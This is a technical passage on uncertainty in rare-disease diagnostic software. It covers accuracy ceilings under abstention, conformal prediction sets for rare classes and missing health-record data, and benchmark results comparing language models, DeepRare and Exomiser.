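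A version with a third option, in which the radiologist also saw the AI's output, reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases. It did so even when its only input was which of the 14 findings was in question, so it had learned only which option was best for each finding. That is much harder to learn for thousands of rare diseases than for 14 common findings. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers into one "expert", so they didn't measure deferral to any individual doctor.

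### The ceiling on selective accuracy

If the software rarely gets the right diagnosis, abstention cannot make it reliable. Suppose it proposes one diagnosis for each of N patients and is right for a share p of them. It then answers a share c, its answer rate, and abstains on the rest. Jiang and colleagues set out the proof in three steps:

1. The software has pN right answers in total, so the answered cases contain at most pN right answers.
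2. There are cN answered cases, so they also contain at most cN right answers.
3. Selective accuracy is the number of right answers among the answered cases divided by cN. It is therefore at most pN/cN = p/c, and at most cN/cN = 1.

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

If software would be right on 40 of 1,000 cases and answers only 100 of them, at most 40 of those answers can be right. Its selective accuracy, the share of its given answers that are right, is therefore at most 40%. This limit depends on how many cases the software answers.

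| Patients answered, out of 1,000 | Highest possible selective accuracy with 40 right answers |
|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 100% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4% |

Rearranging the formula can rule out some targets before any confidence scores are compared. To reach a selective accuracy of t at an answer rate of c, the software needs a base accuracy of at least t × c. For example, a hospital that wants 90% accuracy on the tenth of its patients with the highest confidence scores needs software that is right for at least 9% of all its patients. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on solved cases, several language models fell short of requirements lower than this for ultra-rare diseases.

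Better calibration cannot raise the ceiling, because it changes the confidence attached to each answer but not the answers themselves. Software with 40 right answers before recalibration still has 40 afterwards. The same applies to any other method that selects among the existing answers. The ceiling rises only if the answers change, for example with a more accurate model, or if the definition of success is loosened. If the right diagnosis is in the top five for 150 of the 1,000 patients, and a doctor accepts a top-five list, the ceiling for 100 answered patients is 100%.

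Calibration often doesn't bring software's selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the cases it answers, closer to the highest it could reach. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if calibration keeps the confidence scores in the same order, selective accuracy at a given answer rate doesn't change.

Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It can reorder cases slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, it reduced the expected calibration error but left the distance to the ceiling largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because it changed the order of the cases.

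Software can also fall well below the ceiling for reasons that no confidence score can fix. Suppose 100 men have exactly the same record as the man with burning feet, and 45 of them have Fabry disease. If the software answers "Fabry disease" for all of them, its base accuracy is 45%, and the formula allows 100% accuracy when it answers for only ten. But the records are identical, so whichever ten it selects, it will be right 45% of the time on average. Rabanser and Papernot call this part of the shortfall Bayes noise. The other parts come from a model that is too simple, a poor ordering of the cases, a small test sample, imperfect training, and patients who differ from those in the training data.

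Meeting the requirement p ≥ t × c therefore shows only that a target isn't impossible.

### Split conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, software can return a prediction set. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Split conformal prediction is the variant that requires training the model only once. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

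1. Train the model on some of the solved cases and set aside n others for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, look up the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and subtract it from 1. This is the case's score. A high score means that the true diagnosis looked implausible to the model.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Multiply n + 1 by 0.9 and round up to get a position in this order. The score at that position is the threshold.
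4. For a new patient, include every disease whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.93, the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 7%. For the man with burning feet, the set contains Fabry disease (45%), diabetes (35%) and amyloidosis (15%).

The proof assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, so the order of the 100 people doesn't matter (exchangeability). The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, but it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis.

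The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gives low probabilities to true diagnoses, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for eye diseases, sets built from one model's raw probabilities contained the true answer at most 0.2% of the time, while its conformal sets came close to the target. The procedure did not correct the probabilities, and the paper warns that the guarantee holds only on average and does not ensure reliable predictions for individual patients.

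Exchangeability is a strong assumption for rare diseases. If a hospital calibrates with published case reports, which tend to describe patients thoroughly, the guarantee doesn't extend to patients with sparse records. A prediction set also cannot contain a disease that is missing from the model's list.

### How 90% coverage can leave out every rare disease

Prediction sets can achieve their guaranteed 90% coverage overall and still omit the true diagnosis for every patient with a rare disease. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 10 have rare ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 900 of the 990 and none of the 10, coverage is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

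This happens because overall coverage weights each disease by how common it is:

overall coverage = Σ (share of patients with the disease) × (coverage for that disease)

An alternative is macro-coverage, the plain average of coverage over diseases. If the 990 patients had ten common diseases, each with 91% coverage, and the other 10 patients had ten different rare diseases, macro-coverage would be about 45%. The same distinction separates testing software on patients as they arrive from testing it on one case of each disease.

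Standard conformal prediction tends to give coverage above the target for common classes and below it for rare ones. Models often give rare classes low probabilities even when those classes are correct, so they miss a threshold determined mainly by common classes. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, found this pattern on datasets of photographs with many rare classes.

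### Why separate thresholds need at least nine cases

The obvious solution is to run the procedure separately for each disease, so that the threshold for Fabry disease, for example, comes only from calibration patients with Fabry disease. This class-wise method guarantees 90% coverage for every disease, under the same exchangeability assumption. It works well with a few large categories. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), for instance, uses it to sort patient records, some incomplete, into Parkinson's disease, similar disorders and neither.

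The method cannot rule out a disease that has too few calibration cases. With nine cases, the position of the threshold is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With eight, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The method must then set the threshold at infinity to maintain its coverage guarantee, so every patient's set includes the disease, however implausible it is.

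A coverage target of 1 − α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases for each disease, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. If a hospital aimed for 90% coverage but had fewer than nine calibration cases for each of the roughly 3,200 ultra-rare diseases in Orphanet, every patient's list would contain all 3,200.

### Two compromises between short lists and fair coverage

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, proposed two methods that fall between using one threshold for all classes and using a separate threshold for each class. They tested the methods on images of plants and animals, where rare species have few photographs, much as rare diseases have few patient records.

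**Prevalence-adjusted scores.** Standard conformal prediction includes a disease if its probability for this patient is high enough. Ding and colleagues instead divide that probability by the disease's share of the training cases, and include the disease if

P(disease | patient's findings) / P(disease) ≥ t

The ratio measures how much the findings have raised the chance of the disease. If diabetes accounts for 20% of the training cases and the man with burning feet has a 35% chance of having it, its ratio is 1.75. If a rare disorder accounts for 0.02% of cases and he has a 2% chance of having it, its ratio is 100. The standard threshold of 7% would include diabetes and leave out the rare disorder, but the rare disorder ranks higher on the adjusted score.

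Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves higher macro-coverage with sets of the same average size. They choose t with the ordinary split conformal procedure, so the 90% guarantee for overall coverage still holds. One can also multiply the ratio by a weight for each class. Giving extra weight to 33 at-risk plant species improved coverage of those species and made the sets slightly longer, with no visible change in coverage of the other species. A hospital could give extra weight to treatable diseases in the same way.

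**Interpolated thresholds.** The other method takes a weighted average of the two thresholds for each disease:

threshold = τ × class-wise threshold + (1 − τ) × standard threshold

If a disease has too few calibration cases, its class-wise threshold is infinite, and the method replaces it with 1, the highest possible score. With τ = 0.9 and a standard threshold of 0.93, the disease's threshold becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.993. The prediction set then includes the disease if its predicted probability is at least 0.7%, instead of the 7% required by the standard threshold.

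Averaging two thresholds weakens the guarantee that the prediction set contains the true diagnosis from 90% to 80%. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that diagnosis's score exceeds the average, which means it also exceeds at least one of the two thresholds. The probability of exceeding each threshold is at most 10%, so the probability of exceeding at least one is at most 20%. In the experiments, overall coverage still stayed at about 90%.

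The results below are for 1,081 plant species with a target of 90%.

| Method | Average set size | Overall coverage | Macro-coverage | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| Class-wise | 780 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 2.57 | 90.2% | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 2.24 | 90.1% | 67.1% | 24.8% |

Adding one species to the average list more than halved the number of species that the lists usually missed. Moving the interpolated threshold still closer to the class-wise one lowered the share of usually missed species to 9.8%, with lists averaging 7.58 species.

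The benefit was smaller on a second dataset of 8,142 species. The standard method already had a macro-coverage of 84.9% with lists averaging 10.9 species, and the prevalence-adjusted score raised macro-coverage to 87.5% with lists averaging 11.3 species. The class-wise lists averaged 7,430 species.

Even with the adjusted score, the prediction sets left out the correct species at least half the time for one plant species in six. The figures for individual species are rough, because 69% of them had fewer than ten test photographs. The methods also depend on the model giving a rare class at least some probability. If the model gives a disorder almost no probability, dividing by the disorder's small prevalence may not be enough to get it into the set. If the disorder never occurred in training, the ratio is undefined.

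Another compromise, by Liu and colleagues, makes it harder for common classes to enter a set when the model ranks them low, which leaves more room for rare ones. In one test with 1,000 image classes, this cut the difference in coverage between common and rare classes from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points and shortened the sets. An earlier method, which seems natural for diseases, groups similar classes and gives each group a shared threshold. In Ding and colleagues' tests, it did no better than the standard method because it had too few examples of the rare classes to assign them to a group.

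### A guarantee for the average calibration or for this one

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows why the conformal guarantee is not ideal for rare diseases, even though it holds for any number of calibration cases.

Researchers trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, calibrated it many times with different small samples, and measured the coverage after each calibration against a target of 90%. With 10 calibration cases, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees, but coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations. With 200 cases, no calibration gave coverage below 85%.

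The guarantee applies to average coverage over all possible calibration sets. If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated the same software on 10 of their own patients, average coverage across the hospitals would be at least 90%, but about 200 of them would have coverage below 85%. A hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the software on many patients, so it needs to know the coverage for its own calibration set, which the usual guarantee doesn't provide.

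One can calculate the risk. With 10 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all 10 scores happen to lie within the lowest 85% of the scores in the whole population. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, which matches the experiment. The general formula for n calibration cases is

P(coverage below 1 − b) ≤ P(X ≤ α(n + 1) − 1)

where 1 − α is the target, 1 − b is the lower level that one is worried about, and X is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability b. For a target of 90% and a worrying level of 85%, it gives these limits.

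| Calibration cases | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|
| 9 | 23% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | under 2% |

The formula also applies to class-wise thresholds, where n is the number of cases of a single disease. With nine cases, a disease no longer has to be included in every prediction set, but there is still a chance of up to 23% that its coverage is below 85%. Among 100 such diseases, about 23 could fall below 85%, and identifying them would require data from more patients.

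Thresholds for abstention also require large samples. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many cases they would need to certify, with 90% confidence, that their software is at least 80% accurate on the tenth of ultra-rare patients it is most confident about. They would need about 2,660 answered cases, which means about 26,600 ultra-rare patients. The number is probably so large because the software's measured accuracy was about 81%, and it takes many cases to distinguish 81% from 80%. Certifying 70% accuracy would take only about 50 answered cases.

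These calculations treat patients as independent, but software that correctly diagnoses one patient with a disease will often correctly diagnose the next patient with the same disease. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their 939 ultra-rare patients, who had 207 different diagnoses, provided only as much information as 268 to 322 independent patients. When they tested a certification method that accounts for this dependence on diseases absent from the calibration data, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting.

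## Studies of hospital records and their missing entries

Likelihood ratios and prediction sets both depend on what a missing entry means. Hospital databases hold records on hundreds of thousands of patients, so researchers can compare patients who have a missing entry with patients who don't, and they usually find that the two groups differ.

### Three kinds of missing data

Doctors don't order every test for every patient. They test sicker patients more often, and they often order a test because they already suspect a problem. *Characterizing and managing missing structured data in electronic health records* notes that missing values frequently outnumber recorded ones, and that doctors order some tests only when they suspect a very specific illness. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 laboratory measurements, which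 doctors rarely order all at once.

Statisticians divide missing data into three kinds, depending on what determines whether an entry is blank.

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of a blank has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a measuring device breaks down, or staff forget to fill in a form.
- **Missing at random.** The chance of a blank depends only on entries that are in the record. Suppose a clinic measures iron stores more often when a patient's haemoglobin is low, and always records the haemoglobin. Among patients with the same haemoglobin, it is then a matter of chance who has the iron measurement.
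- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among patients on cheaper fluids, only the most severe cases tend to get the code, so a missing code partly reflects how ill the patient was.

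The term "missing at random" is misleading, because such data can follow a strict pattern, as long as the rest of the record accounts for it. Software can then estimate a missing value from similar patients whose value was recorded. If data are "missing not at random", patients with the measurement differ from patients without it in ways that the record doesn't show. One usually can't tell from the record alone which of the two applies, because checking would require the missing values.

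### What the existence of a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. They modelled whether patients were still alive three years after that period ended, using 272 laboratory tests, each given to at least 1,000 of the patients. For each test, one model used only whether the patient had it. Other models used either its result or its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. All the models accounted for age, sex and race.

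Whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol, they were more likely to survive. The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests (68%) where either one helped predict it.

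The white blood cell count shows how large the effect can be.

| When the doctor ordered the count | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

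Doctors generally order blood tests at 4 am only for patients who are very ill. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

These figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for a blank. About a third of the patients had a white-cell count, and 92.9% of them survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients, so about 48% of those who died had the test, against 33% of those who survived. Before any adjustment for age, the likelihood ratio for death is therefore about 1.45 for having the test and about 0.77 for not having it. Using LIRICAL's ratio of 1 for a blank would discard this mild evidence of good health. These ratios are for death rather than a diagnosis, but Agniel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that predict diagnoses also improved when they included which tests doctors had ordered.

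Sick patients get more tests, so they have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Researchers who keep only well-documented patients in a study will therefore tend to select the sickest. A model built on such data draws on few records of people like the man with burning feet at his first visit.

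### Where the figure of 13.6% comes from

Sometimes a result exists but the doctor can't access it. Papers on diagnostic software still cite a figure of 13.6% for how often this happens in US primary-care visits. For example, *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the figure without giving its date.

*Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005) surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 clinics in Colorado. They filled in a form for each of 1,614 visits between May and December 2003. Laboratory results were missing in 6.1% of visits, letters or dictated notes in 5.4%, and the history or physical examination in 3.7%. The odds of missing information were 2.4 times as high for new patients, and 60% lower when the clinician had full electronic records. Such records are now far more common, so the 2003 rates may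 be too high for today.

*Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* (Burnett, Deelchand and colleagues, 2011) also changes the original survey's finding slightly, stating that the missing information adversely affected care in about half of the cases. In the survey, clinicians judged harm to be at least somewhat likely in 44% of those cases, and nobody checked what happened to the patients.

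Newer figures measure different things. Burnett and colleagues asked surgeons at three British teaching hospitals about 1,161 outpatients in 2009. Key information was missing for 15%, ranging from 4% at one hospital to 27% at another. A Canadian study of 1,800 visits, *Impact of Information Technology on Information Gaps in Canadian Ambulatory Care Encounters*, found that laboratory results were missing 25% of the time for physicians without electronic connections and 11% for those with them. ASTP, the US government's office for health information technology, reported in September 2025 that 10% of patients had repeated a test or procedure in 2024 because earlier results were unavailable, up from 6% in 2020. Electronic records seem to have made missing information less common, but it still occurs.

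All these percentages probably underestimate how much of the information needed by diagnostic software is missing. Clinicians can only report information as missing if they thought to look for it, and a doctor who hasn't considered Fabry disease won't report a missing enzyme level.

Information also gets lost between the conversation and the record. HealthDay's *Primary Care Encounter Notes Often Lack Thoroughness* (2024) describes a study that compared recordings of 49 visits with the notes 11 clinicians wrote about them. The notes left out most of the issues patients had raised. According to the study itself, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, 26% of the notes also had no report of test results. The sample is small, but it suggests that the software could miss a finding, such as never sweating, even when the patient has told the doctor about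 it.

### Four ways to handle a missing enzyme level

The man with burning pain in his hands and feet has never had a test for alpha-galactosidase A, the enzyme that people with Fabry disease lack. Suppose that 45% of men with his findings have a level of about 5% of normal, and that the other 55% have a normal level. Suppose also that software which knows the level gives Fabry disease a probability of 98% if it is low and 2% if it is normal. (These figures are invented.)

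Software can **fill in one value** for the missing result, often the average, which here is 0.45 × 5% + 0.55 × 100%, or about 57% of normal. None of these men has a level close to that. Because 57% is well above the range for Fabry disease, the software would give a probability of about 2%. The doctor would see the disease almost ruled out based on a number nobody measured. Filling in the most common value, 100%, would lead to the same answer.

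Multiple imputation draws a series of plausible values for the missing test and runs the software on each. Of 20 draws, about 9 would be low and 11 normal, so the average probability would be (9 × 98% + 11 × 2%) / 20, or 45%, which is correct given what the record contains. The individual results split between 2% and 98%, so the doctor can also see that the diagnosis depends on this one test.

The draws can be wrong in either direction, depending on the data used to train the imputation model. If the model was trained on records from a general hospital with almost no Fabry patients, all 20 draws might be normal. The software would then return 2% again, and the agreement between the 20 runs would make that figure look reliable. If doctors at that hospital measured the enzyme only in men with an affected relative, and didn't write down the family history, the measured levels would be low more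 often than those of untested men with the same record. The draws would then make Fabry disease look too likely.

The developer can add a **missingness indicator**, an entry that is 1 if the enzyme level is missing and 0 if it isn't. The model can then learn how patients without the test differ from patients with it, information of the kind Agniel and colleagues found highly predictive. But the patterns it learns partly reflect one hospital's testing habits.

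Another approach is to train a separate model for each pattern of missing entries. A model trained without enzyme levels, for example, doesn't need an estimated value for patients who lack that measurement. But 10 measurements can be present or missing in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and most combinations will have few patients or none. Decision trees offer a compromise, because a single tree can send patients with a missing level down a separate branch.

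Developers can combine these methods, and filling in missing values doesn't necessarily remove the information that they were missing. In the cancer model, a separate network fills in missing laboratory values, but the part that makes the prediction still receives some information about which ones were missing.

### Why average coverage fails patients with many blanks

Most research on conformal prediction with missing data is about predicting numbers rather than diagnoses. The software returns an interval instead of a list of possible diagnoses, and coverage is the share of patients whose true value lies inside the interval.

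Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that filling in missing values and then running standard conformal prediction still gives the promised average coverage. This holds for all three kinds of missing data and almost any method of filling in, provided the method treats all patients alike. The proof does not extend to each pattern of missing values separately.

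For a simple linear model with one missing measurement, their formula for the narrowest valid 90% interval becomes

width = 2 × 1.645 × √(β²v + σ²)

Here β is the effect of the missing measurement on the outcome, v is the variance that remains in that measurement once the rest of the record is known, and σ² is the variance of the outcome that would remain even with a complete record. A missing measurement therefore widens the interval most when it has a large effect on the outcome and the other entries predict it poorly.

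Suppose software predicts how much kidney function a patient will lose in a year, with σ = 1, β = 2 for the enzyme level, and v = 1. To contain the true value 90% of the time, the prediction needs a margin of ±1.64 for patients with complete records and ±3.68 for patients without an enzyme level. If a tenth of patients lack the level and the software uses the same margin for everyone, ±1.84 is enough for 90% coverage on average. But that margin contains the true value for 93.4% of patients with complete records and only 59% of the others, who are too few to pull the average below 90%.

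Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, found gaps of this size in simulated data with ten measurements. Filling in the missing values and then applying the standard procedure gave an average coverage of 90.6%, but coverage was only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing values and below 90% for more than 100 of the 1,024 patterns.

Missingness indicators help but don't solve the problem. In Zaffran and colleagues' simulations, the model received an indicator for every measurement, but its intervals hardly widened as more measurements went missing.

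### Calibrating on equally sparse records

Zaffran and colleagues' remedy is to make the calibration patients' records as incomplete as the new patient's. If the new patient lacks an enzyme level and a heart scan, the stricter of their two versions works as follows:

1. Keep only the calibration patients who have no blanks apart from those two entries.
2. Delete the enzyme level and the heart scan from the records of the patients who have them.
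3. Fill in the blanks with the same method as for the new patient, and calculate the threshold in the usual way.

The errors on these patients measure how well the model predicts without the two tests, so the interval is as wide as it needs to be. The other version keeps every calibration patient, including those with additional blanks, and temporarily copies those blanks into the new patient's record. This avoids discarding data but tends to make the intervals too wide.

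The guarantee for both versions holds only if data are missing completely at random, which is a serious restriction in medicine. For example, a patient who has no enzyme level on record because the doctor never suspected Fabry disease differs from one whose doctor did suspect it and whose enzyme level was later deleted.

Zaffran and colleagues tested the method on 28,855 severely injured patients in TraumaBase, a French trauma registry. They predicted platelet count on arrival from seven measurements, of which 7% were missing on average. Both versions brought coverage closer to 90% for each pattern of missing values and shortened the intervals. The standard procedure's coverage fell below 90% for patients with complete records, so low coverage in real data isn't always limited to sparse records. The comparison left out seven patterns with 200 patients or fewer, for which calibration is hardest.

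Later work tries to avoid assuming that data are missing completely at random. The proof in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) still relies on this assumption, although coverage held up in simulations of all three kinds of missing data. Fan, Park and colleagues' method has a proof for all three. It fills in the calibration records with random plausible values, deletes the entries that the new patient lacks, and then gives more weight to the records that most resemble real patients with the same entries missing. The proof assumes that the weights are correct, but in practice they are estimates. Their experiments used simulated data and some real datasets, including one on the strength of concrete.

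A second method from the same group, described in *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026), has had a clinical test. It sets a threshold for each patient without filling in missing values, using decision trees that accept blanks and a list of which entries are missing. One version guarantees 90% coverage among all patients who lack a particular measurement, such as the enzyme level, whatever else is missing. This is easier to achieve than a guarantee for every combination of missing entries, because far more patients share one missing entry than share a whole combination.

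The test used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. The data included 300 measurements, 1,000 calibration patients, and 2,331 test patients with 50 patterns of missing entries. A comparison method that filled in the missing entries and flagged them had an average coverage of 89.0%, but 27 of the 50 patterns were below 90%. Some would be below 90% by chance, since the average pattern had fewer than 50 test patients, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. The shortfall averaged 4.9 percentage points per pattern for the comparison method and less than 0.5 points for the new method, and the two methods' intervals were about the same width.

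The remaining failures were in rare patterns. Patterns with coverage below 85% had appeared in the calibration data only 1.58 times on average. Zaffran and colleagues' methods were impractical on this dataset because the stricter version often gave intervals of unlimited width and the other did not finish in a reasonable time.

### When ordering habits change

What a model learns from missing entries depends on who orders tests and why. Suppose doctors at one hospital order the enzyme test for 60% of patients with Fabry disease and 3% of similar patients without it. The order alone has a likelihood ratio of 20. A second hospital tests everyone with unexplained protein in the urine, so an order there adds no information about Fabry disease beyond the urine finding. If the second hospital uses the first hospital's model, a patient with a 1% chance of the disease will appear to have a 17% chance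 as soon as the doctor orders the test.

Such differences are plausible. In Burnett and colleagues' study of three hospitals, the proportion of patients with missing information varied about sixfold between hospitals. Habits also change over time within a hospital. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses.

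Direct tests across hospitals are harder to find. Zaffran and colleagues cite differences in hospital practice as a reason to want valid coverage for every pattern of missing data, but they didn't test their method across hospitals. Zhou and colleagues trained four language models on MIMIC-IV notes to recognise when a patient's notes don't contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. Accuracy was 59% to 66% on other MIMIC-IV notes and averaged 50% on notes from the University of Minnesota. Differences in ordering habits may have contributed to the drop, but the Minnesota notes were also much shorter, averaging 955 words instead of 1,640.

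### From common outcomes to rare diseases

Hospitals can measure outcomes such as survival, platelet counts and length of stay in thousands of patients. None of these studies measured what a missing entry means for a rare disease, so any conclusion about that is an inference.

Calibration will almost certainly be harder, because the minimum of nine calibration cases per disease becomes nine for each combination of a disease and a pattern of missing entries. A hospital with 40 Fabry patients spread evenly over ten patterns would have only four patients per pattern.

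Most people with a rare disease go through a period when no doctor suspects it, so the decisive test will be missing from nearly all their records, as it is from nearly everyone else's. If general practitioners order the enzyme test for 5% of men with Fabry disease and 0.1% of other men with similar complaints, an order has a likelihood ratio of 50, but a missing test has a ratio of 0.95. LIRICAL's ratio of 1 would then be nearly right, and more accurate than it would be for a missing white-cell count. In a genetics clinic that orders the test for 90% of men with Fabry disease and 30% of the others, a missing test would have a ratio of 0.14 and cut the odds of Fabry disease sevenfold.

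## Tests on solved rare-disease cases

One hospital rarely has enough patients with any single rare disease to show how well software diagnoses it. Researchers therefore collect cases with confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals and publications. They give the software each patient's findings without the diagnosis, then check where the correct diagnosis appears in the software's ranking.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

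A language model might answer "geleophysic dysplasia", a disorder of bone growth, when the recorded diagnosis is "geleophysic dysplasia 2". Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, count this as correct because the findings alone don't show which gene is responsible. They used a program to convert each answer into an entry in Mondo, a disease ontology. Human judges are less consistent. In an earlier study of 80 published cases, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores.

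Other researchers score answers differently. Jiang and colleagues require the exact entry in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, while in the DeepRare study, GPT-4o decided whether an answer matched. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Language models against Exomiser

Reese and colleagues gave 5,213 published cases, covering 378 genetic diseases, to seven language models and to Exomiser. The cases had an average of 16 HPO terms each. None of the systems received DNA data.

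| System | Right diagnosis first | In top 3 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024), the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (July 2024), the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser also led when the researchers grouped the cases by number of findings, including among the 1,805 cases with the fewest. But some of Reese's co-authors helped develop Exomiser, and all the language models tested are now old.

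A language model can do much better if it is allowed to look things up. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes DeepRare, a system in which a central language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, directs more than 40 tools that search the literature, disease databases and earlier cases. DeepRare proposes diagnoses, then searches for evidence for and against them. If none of them holds up, it gathers more evidence and tries again rather than abstaining.

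DeepRare's Recall@1 averaged 57.2% across its test sets, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. DeepRare's results ranged from 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers to 29% on 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital's records. Adding DNA data raised its Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% on 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, where Exomiser reached 55.9%.

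Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. Both received only the HPO terms, although the physicians could use search engines. DeepRare ranked the right diagnosis first in 64.4% of cases and the physicians in 54.6%. The researchers dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because physicians considered them too poorly documented to diagnose, so the comparison leaves out the patients for whom uncertainty matters most.

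### Why the averages vary so much

The meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3%. Systems with extra training, a search function or several reasoning steps averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. Eleven of the 19 results came from systems using GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

The pooled figure is a poor predictor of performance in any particular clinic, because nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. The choice of test cases seemed to affect results more than the choice of system. Recall@1 averaged 52.0% on the RareBench collection and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, the source of Reese and colleagues' cases.

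One likely reason is that Phenopacket Store has rarer diseases. Nguyen and colleagues found that 52.8% of its diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3% in RareBench, although they could match only about half of the Phenopacket Store diseases to Orphanet. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a third collection had about the same share of these diseases as RareBench, yet language models alone scored 16–20% on it and 32–46% on RareBench. The third collection has one case per disease, while parts of RareBench have many, so a model that diagnoses a few diseases well can score highly on those parts.

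Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as having a high risk of bias. In 18 of them, the test cases might have been in the model's training data. No study had tested a system on new patients as they arrived.

### Screening at the first visit

All these tests assume that someone already suspects a rare disease. In *RareAlert*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify patients with any rare disease from their age, sex, history and physical examination. Ten language models each gave every patient a risk score, another program combined the scores, and the researchers trained one small model to reproduce the combined score.

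The language models' own scores needed this correction because they were most often 75 to 80 for patients without a rare disease, not far below the most common range of 85 to 90 for patients with one. At the chosen threshold, the final model flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others.

In the paper's dataset, 81.8% of the patients the model flagged had a rare disease, but so did about a quarter of all patients. If 50 of 1,000 patients in a general practice had an unrecognised rare disease, the model would flag 39 of them and 62 others, so 39% of those flagged would have one. If only 10 patients had one, the share would be 11%. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the dataset combines published case reports with notes from a Boston hospital, and a model might partly tell rare diseases from common ones by how the text is written.

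Chen and colleagues later built RareAlert into RareLens, which also proposes diagnoses, treatments and a prognosis. They describe a larger screening model and a slightly different dataset, but report the same results as in the RareAlert paper, to three decimal places. The 81.8% is consistent with the 27% share of rare diseases in the RareLens dataset but not with the 24% share in the RareAlert paper, so the description of the test in that paper may be wrong.

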